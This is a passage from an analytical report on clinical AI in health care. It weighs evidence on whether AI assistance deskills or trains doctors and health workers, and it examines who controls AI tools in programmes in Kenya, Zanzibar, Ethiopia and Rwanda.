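| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. They seemed to keep more than half of the gain afterwards, but the retained gain disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates each did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. The experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage.

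Pedersen and colleagues conclude that AI neither built nor eroded skill. Their results are reassuring, but a moderate loss remains possible. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 24% reduction in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% increase. A 24% reduction would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors reached the last phase about two years after joining the study, on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

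The Norwegian and Polish results may both be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, the effect may wear off once the tool is gone, which one would expect of a habit. The Norwegian measure also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would miss a decline limited to those.

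In a third study, doctors alternated between AI-assisted and unaided work, as in Poland, but for three years. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, equipped half the examination rooms at one Japanese centre with AI and analysed 4,712 matched colonoscopies. Unaided detection improved among doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients, and didn't change significantly among the rest. Doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, which weakens this evidence. The research team also included developers of the software, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* acknowledges.

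Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, note a more worrying result in the Japanese data, where doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and only 16 in the rooms with it. Henry and East suggest that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura answers that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, large enough to find without AI, so the patients in the two sets of rooms probably differed in some way the matching had missed. That is plausible, but it weakens the reassuring result, because unmeasured differences between patients could also affect the trend in detection.

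### Trainees who learn with AI

AI clearly helps trainees while they are using it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) combines five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and finds higher detection with the software. Its priority for research is the effect on trainees' later unaided work.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three Polish doctors who had trained with AI with three who had trained without it. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies during training. The study covered the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor did afterwards, all without AI. Doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions,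 which are flat and easy to overlook (12.5% compared with 7.1%).

They spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, although inspection times were missing for 38% of patients. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that they had learned to look more carefully because of frequent alerts during training. If so, working with AI can create lasting good habits as well as bad ones.

The comparison covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who weren't randomly assigned to their training. Among the seven less experienced doctors in Norway, the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp ranged from 22% to 46% between doctors before any of them used AI. If the Polish trainees differed as much in natural ability, two randomly chosen groups of three would differ by five percentage points or more over a third of the time, even if their training made no difference. The result justifies a randomised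 trial with more trainees, but it doesn't establish that AI teaches them to spot polyps better.

In all four studies of unaided work, doctors looked for growths on a video. A community health worker who asks a chatbot about a feverish child has to choose questions, weigh the answers and decide whether to refer the child to a clinic. The Polish decline and the Norwegian stability are therefore little evidence of whether that worker would gain or lose those skills.

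### Fewer red alerts on the first draft in Nairobi

The main evidence that AI can teach frontline workers comes from the 2025 study of AI Consult at Penda Health's clinics. Korom and colleagues counted the visits in which the tool gave a red alert on its first check of any part of the notes, before the clinical officer had seen its advice on that part. Among officers with the tool, the share of these visits fell from 45% at the start of the study to 35% at the end.

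Among officers without access, whose alerts the software recorded but did not show, the share stayed between 45% and 50%. Penda relaxed some alert thresholds during the first month, and patients' illnesses change with the season, but these probably don't explain the difference between the groups, since both should have affected the two groups about equally.

One alert could still prevent another without teaching the officer anything. For example, an alert about a missing temperature might lead the officer to measure it, notice a fever, and write a better diagnosis. Korom and colleagues therefore looked separately at the checks on the patient's history, which come first. Red alerts fell there too, so earlier alerts preventing later ones can't fully explain the decline.

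#### Better medicine or better notes?

An officer who always took patients' temperatures but seldom recorded them would get fewer red alerts just by recording them. The records would be more useful to the next clinician, but the officer's medical skill would not have improved.

First-draft red alerts about treatment also fell, which is harder to attribute to fuller notes. Even so, an officer might learn that an antibiotic passes the check if the notes mention signs of a bacterial infection, and the software can't detect whether the officer actually looked for those signs.

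Besides the software, these officers had Penda's coaching and rankings, and coaches asked them to write their notes during the visit instead of afterwards. The 10-point fall is the combined effect of the software and these measures, and the study can't separate the two.

Korom and colleagues also did not report a test without the tool. The officers whose first drafts improved knew that a check was coming, and might have returned to their earlier habits without it. Penda could find out by having the software record alerts without showing them to some of these officers for a month. Observers in the consulting room, or actors posing as patients, could show whether the care had changed along with the notes.

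Penda may already have the data for a cheaper test, because the control group of the 2026 trial probably included officers who had just used AI Consult for weeks in an earlier study. Researchers could compare them with officers in the same control group who had not had it in that study. Both studies assigned officers at random, so the comparison would be fair, but with about 50 officers it could detect only a large difference.

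### Higher scores with the model at hand

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (Qazi et al., Nature Health, 2026) reports a much larger effect than the one in Nairobi. Fifty-eight physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases. Those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

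These results don't measure retained skill, because the physicians who scored 71.4% could consult GPT-4o as they answered. They might have learned a great deal from it, or copied its answers and remembered nothing. To find out, the researchers would have to test both groups on new cases a month later, without the model.

The trial also can't show what the physicians learned from their training in AI, because everyone in both groups took a 20-hour course on using AI tools and recognising their mistakes, according to LUMS, the university where Qazi works. The course may have taught them to use the model well. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an American trial in which access to GPT-4 barely changed physicians' scores (76% with it and 74% without), although the model alone scored 92%. But the physicians in Pakistan also started from a much lower score and had more to gain. Knowing how to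 question a chatbot is useful, but only when the physician has a working internet connection.

GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. Yet physicians outperformed it in 31% of cases. According to Qazi, these cases involved warning signs and details of context that the model seems to have missed. A safety check depends on physicians noticing what the model misses, so keeping that ability matters more for patients than matching the model in the other 69% of cases.

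#### Students who couldn't tell good advice from bad

An exercise with 185 second-year medical students shows why AI advice may not teach much by itself. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*) gave the students a lecture on AI's strengths and limits, then a case to diagnose. Each student ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again.

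Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and didn't change for the other 94. The weakest students gained the most, perhaps partly because they had the most room to improve. Both the students who improved and those who got worse reported more influence from the AI than those whose accuracy didn't change. They noticed that it had changed their minds but apparently didn't know whether it had made them more accurate.

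A student in that position can learn a mistake as easily as a fact. Hayden and colleagues recommend that teachers discuss the case with students afterwards. Their exercise covered one case on one occasion, so it doesn't show whether students were better at diagnosis the following week.

### Designs meant to teach

Having doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's has done poorly at catching errors, but it makes more sense as practice, because they have to reach a diagnosis themselves. If a hospital records these first answers, as the trial by Everett and colleagues did, it could also use them to track skill over time. If its doctors get 75% of their first answers right this year and 68% next year on similar cases, their skill may be slipping. However, they might also be putting less effort into their first answers because they know the AI's is coming.

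Feedback would address the problem that Hayden and colleagues found, but it requires someone who knows the right answer, and having a specialist review each case is expensive. Planting errors is cheaper. If a doctor approved a draft with a planted overdose, the software could point it out at once, so a test of how often doctors catch errors would also teach them. Researchers would still need to measure the effect on skill.

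In their letter, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation without AI. After the software arrived, the Polish doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without it. If their skill did decline, this unaided work didn't prevent it. The Japanese doctors also alternated between aided and unaided work, and their detection didn't decline. Unaided work may help only if doctors treat it as practice and find out afterwards what they missed.

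Practising without AI can also put patients at risk. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, every 100 colonoscopies done without AI for practice would leave about eight patients with undetected adenomas. Many of these would be small and might never cause harm, and studies of routine care often find a smaller benefit from AI. Doctors could practise on recorded videos without putting patients at risk.

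| Design | Evidence on unaided skill | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | None from Everett and colleagues, who tested accuracy with AI | About a minute per case |
| Alerts with coaching and rankings | Fewer red alerts on first drafts in Nairobi, with the tool still on | Staff time for coaching |
| Alternating between AI and unaided work | Detection fell in Poland and held up in Japan | Possibly more missed adenomas on days without AI |
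| Training with AI, then working without it | Higher detection among three Polish doctors than among three others | The software, and a risk that trainees come to depend on it |

Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to audit performance with AI and without it separately. This works for a department but hardly for an individual doctor. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% requires about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the change and as many after it. Most doctors in the Norwegian trial did between 70 and 325 in each phase.

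### What happens to the catch rate

A reviewer who can no longer read an X-ray unaided is unlikely to notice when the AI has misread it. Suppose an AI misreads 100 of 1,000 X-rays and a nurse corrects 60 of them, without changing any correct readings. If the share of errors the nurse corrects then falls by a fifth, about the same relative drop as in the Polish detection rate, the nurse will correct only 48, and the number of wrong readings that reach patients will rise by 30%, from 40 to 52.

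The clinic might never notice the nurse's decline, because the AI still gets most X-rays right and overall accuracy would only slip from 96.0% to 94.8%. Planting errors in the AI's readings or regularly testing the nurse without the tool would reveal it.

A better AI could make up for the lost skill. If the clinic upgraded to a model that misread only 50 of the 1,000 X-rays, the less skilled nurse would miss 26 of those errors, fewer than the 40 missed originally. A clinic might reasonably accept some deskilling in exchange for fewer missed errors, as long as the software keeps working. When the software fails, a nurse whose unaided accuracy has dropped from 70% to 56% would misread 44 of every 100 X-rays instead of 30.

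## Who controls the tool: interviews and programme records on local ownership

A clinic depends more on whoever runs the software when its nurses can do less without it. Local ownership is meant to give control of the software to the clinic, its staff or the country's health ministry. Almost any programme can be called locally owned, so it helps to ask questions with checkable answers. In the table, a prompt is the written instructions that set how the model behaves.

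| Question | What would show that local people have this power |
|---|---|
| Who can read the logs? | Staff can list last month's AI outputs, and what clinicians did with them, without asking the developer |
| Who can change the thresholds and prompts? | Staff can point to a change they made and the date it took effect |
| Who can replace the model? | The contract allows it, and someone has tested the tool on a second model |
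| Who can switch it off? | A named person can stop it the same day, and patients still get care |
| Who pays? | A local budget covers the tool after the grant ends |
| Who answers to patients? | A patient who received bad advice knows where to complain, and someone there can investigate |

The answers also need to identify the owner, because a health ministry might have all of these powers while the nurse in a village clinic has none.

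### Approving outputs gives a clinician none of these powers

Suppose a doctor who approves AI-drafted replies notices that the drafts give the wrong dose of a children's fever medicine. The doctor can correct each draft, but can't look up how many colleagues have approved the same mistake, rewrite the prompt that causes it, or move the clinic to a different model. If the developer changes the model overnight, the doctor may find out only when the drafts change. Being responsible for each reply doesn't give the doctor control over the software.

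In Bangalore, doctors' corrections to CataractBot changed its later answers only because a senior surgeon could add the corrections to the hospital's approved information. Otherwise, the doctors would have kept fixing the same answers. Clinicians can also stop using a voluntary tool, as many British practices did with the AI stethoscope. This protects them from a bad tool but doesn't improve it, and they can't opt out when the software checks every record automatically.

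A medical director can hold all of these powers without reading any drafts, so requiring a clinician to approve each output does not increase local ownership.

### What organisations in the field report

Most evidence on local ownership comes from organisations describing their own work. They know details that outsiders don't, but they have reasons to present their programmes favourably.

#### Donor-funded pilots

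PATH's *AI and Public Health* (2026) is the least flattering of these accounts. In 2025, PATH, a global health non-profit, held six online panel discussions with the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Its summary describes most AI health initiatives as "fragmented, pilot-based, and donor-driven", with little evidence of national ownership. This description is based on the opinions of people who work in the field, not on a count of projects. PATH promotes AI in health, so it has no obvious reason to understate the success of these projects, although it may want donors to fund them for longer.

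The panels mostly cite money as the reason. Donors pay for a first version, and governments hesitate to take it on because they know the funding may disappear. Buyers also tend to budget for licences and devices and forget the larger costs, which PATH lists as cleaning data, redesigning work, training staff, checking the algorithm continuously, and maintaining the system. A programme that rents its model also risks the company changing it without notice.

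#### Zanzibar's open-source system

Medic's *The years before the model* describes how an open-source tool, one whose code anyone may read and change, became a national system. Medic is a non-profit that maintains the Community Health Toolkit, software for community health programmes. Another organisation, D-tree, worked with Zanzibar's government for more than a decade to build the country's programme, Jamii ni Afya, using the toolkit. The programme has grown from three modules to fourteen, and its volunteers have become paid government workers. Medic adds that changes made in Zanzibar have gone back into the shared toolkit for other countries to use.

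D-tree then identified seven possible uses of AI and pursued one, an assistant for the supervisors who spent hours each month compiling data. The assistant answers in Kiswahili on WhatsApp, using the programme's own data and ministry-approved protocols.

Zanzibar controls some parts of the tool more than others. The ministry approves the protocols, and the government can hire anyone competent to change the toolkit's code. But the messages travel through WhatsApp, which Meta owns, and Medic does not name the AI model or its owner, so Zanzibar could own its records system without owning the AI that reads from it. The government also needs programmers to use its right to change the code, and Medic's account doesn't show whether Zanzibar could manage without D-tree.

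#### Ethiopia's call centre

In 2026, Last Mile Health, a non-profit that supports community health workers in Africa, published five principles for AI. Workers should keep the authority to override the tool. Governments should help design it and plan from the first day to own it. The tool should work with little power and no internet, people should review its output, and someone should keep monitoring it after launch.

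The organisation is applying these principles in Ethiopia, where it built HEP Assist with the health ministry. A community health worker with a difficult case phones a clinical supervisor, who consults an AI tool based only on ministry protocols and talks the worker through the decision. By March 2026, more than 650 workers had used the service in over 6,700 consultations. Last Mile Health reports a 90% "resolution rate", which means that the caller got the guidance she asked for, whether or not it was right. Accuracy matters because the service exists to fix wrong decisions. Last Mile Health cites studies in which community health workers managed only about a third of cases correctly.

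The next step is to give the tool directly to at least 1,800 workers, without the call agents. This would give workers more control over when and how they use it, but it would also remove a check. A supervisor now reads the AI's answer before the worker hears it. After the change, the only reviewer would be the worker, who is asking because she is unsure. Last Mile Health has promised clinical review to catch the AI's errors before they reach patients, and this change would be a good test of that promise. Before withdrawing the supervisors, Last Mile Health could plant errors in a set of practice cases and compare how many the supervisors and the workers catch.

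### Two programmes that use OpenAI's models or money

#### AI Consult

Penda Health has most of the powers in the table. It used the logs to rank its clinicians, relaxed the threshold for red alerts, and switched the tool off for about half of its clinicians in each study. Its own reviewers investigated the two deaths in the first study.

Penda has less control over the model. AI Consult runs on technology from OpenAI, which could raise its prices or withdraw the model. If the price rose tenfold, from the trial's 4 cents per patient to 40 cents, it would exceed the 15 cents that officers saved on antibiotics, though a clinic might still consider it good value. Switching to another company's model would probably cost Penda more in testing than in fees, because it would have to find out again which alerts are wrong and which ones clinicians ignore.

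#### Horizon 1000

Control of Horizon 1000 is much less clear. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics by 2028. Jerving (2026), in *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health*, calls the programme "country-led" and reports that it will start in Rwanda, followed by Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria.

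OpenAI's launch statement, *Horizon 1000* (2026), promises to support African leaders but gives no terms for data, logs, the choice of model, or how a country could leave. In an opinion piece, ICTworks asks whether patients' symptoms will go to servers in the United States, which is OpenAI's default; who keeps the adapted model if Rwanda adapts one using its own health data; and who pays after 2028. The public documents don't answer any of these questions. Rwanda may have negotiated good terms in private, so the lack of published terms doesn't prove that it lacks control, but Rwandan patients and health workers can't check what was agreed.

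There is also little public information about progress. At the launch, a Rwandan health ministry official told the Associated Press that the tools should strengthen clinical judgement, and iAfrica reported that more than 50 Rwandan clinics would pilot them. Six months later, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) still described the 1,000 clinics as a plan and did not say how many had been reached. The same week, Gates (2026), in *Paul E. Farmer Butaro Dialogues on Health Equity and Innovation*, said that local institutions would have to work out whether the software recognises local languages well enough and covers the most important conditions.

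Rwanda is in a better position than many countries to exercise control. According to allAfrica's *Bill Gates in Rwanda to Explore Health, AI Progress* (2026), the country already has digital records for community health work and a national centre that analyses data from clinics and hospitals. ICTworks reports that Rwanda is also exploring a health platform with Anthropic, which gives it an alternative to OpenAI.

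Dependence on one funder suggests weaker local control. The Gates Foundation has pledged up to $7.5 million for Rwanda's AI Scaling Hub, the body meant to spread AI tools in the country. It also paid for the AI Consult trial, and allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026) reports that the foundation will spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years. In the foundation's *Principles guiding our work with AI* (2026), its chief executive, Mark Suzman, writes of supporting governments as they set their own priorities. I have no reason to doubt his sincerity, but a ministry may still find it hard to reject a tool when the same foundation pays for the tool, the local experts and much of the research.

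#### Who pays in 2029

ICTworks calculates that $50 million comes to $50,000 per clinic, and warns that someone will have to pay to run the models once that money is spent. The running cost may be smaller than this warning suggests. A clinic with 12,000 visits a year, roughly the average in Penda's 2025 study, would pay about $480 a year at 4 cents a visit. Models process Kinyarwanda less efficiently than English, so costs could be higher in Rwanda, but even at three times the price the clinic would pay under $1,500 a year.

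The other costs on PATH's list seem more likely to end the programme. Someone has to be paid to replace broken tablets, train new staff and check the tool's advice. A ministry that plans only for OpenAI's fees could lose the programme even if the model is cheap.

#### What governments can negotiate

The terms of health data agreements can change when a government or its citizens object. Kenya signed a $1.6 billion health agreement with the United States in December 2025, according to ICTworks. An earlier draft would have given American agencies access to Kenya's national health database under American law. After a consumer group sued and civil society groups protested, the two sides amended the agreement so that Kenyan law prevails. Ghana, Nigeria and Zambia rejected similar data agreements.

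These cases concern data sharing, and an AI company that can leave a small market may be harder to influence. ICTworks therefore suggests that about twenty countries bargain together and put audit rights, data location and exit clauses into every contract. It also quotes Hilda Barasa of the Tony Blair Institute, who points out that coordination between African governments is very costly. A single ministry could start without that coordination by publishing the answers to the six questions before it signs a contract.

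### What frontline workers experience

#### Extra work

Even when a ministry owns a tool, its health workers may experience it mainly as another task. PATH's panels heard that workers complain of "too many portals to update" and that many pay for their own phones and data. Frequent software changes and abandoned systems have also made workers wary of new tools. Some AI models flagged every patient as high-risk, which left community health workers with a long list of alarms and no clear way to act on them.

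Reviewing the AI can also be extra work. In Rajasthan, nurse-midwives left most of ASHABot's questions unanswered, partly because nobody paid them for the work. An opinion piece on allAfrica asks whether Rwanda's community health workers will gain "real support and recognition" along with their new digital duties. Workers have reason to disagree if a programme counts their unpaid reviewing as local ownership.

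#### Freedom to disagree

Last Mile Health cites a Community Health Impact Coalition survey of more than 200 community health workers in 12 countries. The survey found that 80% use AI tools in their daily work, 50% have had little or no training in them, and one in six do not feel confident about when to question or override the AI. Last Mile Health doesn't say how the coalition recruited the workers. If it recruited them online, the 80% is probably too high for community health workers in general.

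The other five in six may be overconfident. In the experiment with drafted patient messages, most physicians trusted the AI, yet nearly all of them missed an error. A programme can use a survey to find out whether workers feel free to disagree, but it needs cases with known answers to check whether they disagree at the right times.

Hierarchy complicates workers' freedom to override the AI. Last Mile Health wants workers to override advice that goes against their judgement, while PATH's compendium recommends that community health workers sort patients by urgency and leave decisions to medical officers. Both can be reasonable, but a worker needs to know which rule applies when the tool recommends sending home a child who looks very ill. The safest rule is probably to let workers refer any patient despite the AI's advice, but require a clinician's agreement before they withhold a referral that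 the AI recommends. The health centre would have to track needless referrals, because too many would overload it.

How the advice reaches workers also matters. In Ethiopia's call centre, a worker who disagrees with the AI must also disagree with a supervisor. Putting the health ministry's name on a tool, as ASHABot's welcome message did, may lead to better protocols but may also make users less likely to question its advice.

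#### Surveillance and blame

A clinic can't monitor the AI without also recording what its workers do. According to Last Mile Health, one benefit of AI is that it helps supervisors find the workers who need more support, but the same records could also help a supervisor decide whom to discipline. Penda's clinicians fixed more of the flagged problems after they saw their rankings, but the rankings also gave them a reason to follow a red alert they believed was wrong.

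Evidence from workers is weaker here. The nurse-midwives in Rajasthan worried about looking ignorant, and some of Penda's staff worried about losing their jobs, but neither group described punishment for following or ignoring the AI. PATH's panels discussed responsibility, but mainly as a dispute between developers and the organisations that run the tools. Developers expect health systems and regulators to take responsibility, while the organisations want developers to build in the safeguards. A community health worker has less power than either side and is the person the family knows.

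Interviewers could ask more specific questions, such as whether anyone has ever questioned the worker about overriding the tool, who can see the worker's overrides, and what happened the last time the tool's advice was wrong. The interviewer should not work for the programme, because a worker who fears surveillance is unlikely to say so to the people who run the system.

### Does local control make a tool safer?

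#### Faster fixes

The case for local ownership as a safety measure is that local staff notice faults sooner and can fix them without waiting for a distant company. Suppose a chatbot answers 500 questions a day and misreads a local abbreviation in one of every 200, giving 2.5 wrong answers a day. The total would be 10 wrong answers if a local team fixed the fault in 4 days, and 150 if a company took 60 days.

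Penda's changes to AI Consult show that local teams can make such fixes. But programme records like these can't show that local control reduces errors overall, because a foreign company with good support staff might have fixed the same faults just as quickly. Researchers can use contracts, logs and invoices to establish who has the power to change a tool and whether they have done so, and interviews to learn why staff do or don't report problems.

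To measure how local control affects safety, a ministry could give the same tool to every district and randomly choose half of them to control their own prompts and thresholds, while the other half sends requests for changes to the developer. Outside clinicians would grade a sample of answers from both groups without knowing which group each answer came from, and the ministry would record how long each reported fault took to fix.

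#### Fixes that cause new errors

Small teams can also make a tool worse. Suppose the local team's new prompt fixes the abbreviation problem but raises the chatbot's error rate on everything else from 2% to 3%. That adds about 5 wrong answers a day, twice as many as the abbreviation problem caused. The team would hear no more complaints about the abbreviation and might think the update had worked.

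To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, experts would have to grade about 3,800 answers from each version. At the $9.17 per assessment that researchers paid in Rwanda, this would cost about $70,000, while running the chatbot for a year at 4 cents per question would cost only about $7,300. Few clinics could afford such a test for every update, and a company's unannounced change to its model would require one too.

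A cheaper method is to run both versions on the same questions and have experts grade only the answers in which the advice changed. If an update changes the advice in 5% of 4,000 questions, experts would grade 200 pairs of answers at a cost of about $3,700, with roughly the same chance of detecting the rise. The questions that Rwanda's community health workers recorded would be suitable. The saving depends on software that reliably detects changed advice, even when the only change is one digit in a dose.

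Even a well-funded team may judge its own tool too leniently. Penda's quality team found no unsafe advice in its sample, but outside physicians found some in theirs, probably because the physicians applied a different standard. This is a reason for the owner not to set the standard alone.

Countries could divide this work between local and central teams. PATH's compendium describes how Catalonia's regional health system evaluates each AI tool before deployment and tracks more than 180 AI projects, which no single clinic could do. A ministry could maintain one set of test questions and pay one group of graders for all its clinics. Clinics could still read their logs, report faults and switch the tool off at once, but a new prompt or model would have to pass the central test before they used it. This would slow fixes, so the ministry would also need a quick way to turn off one faulty kind of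 advice without losing the rest.
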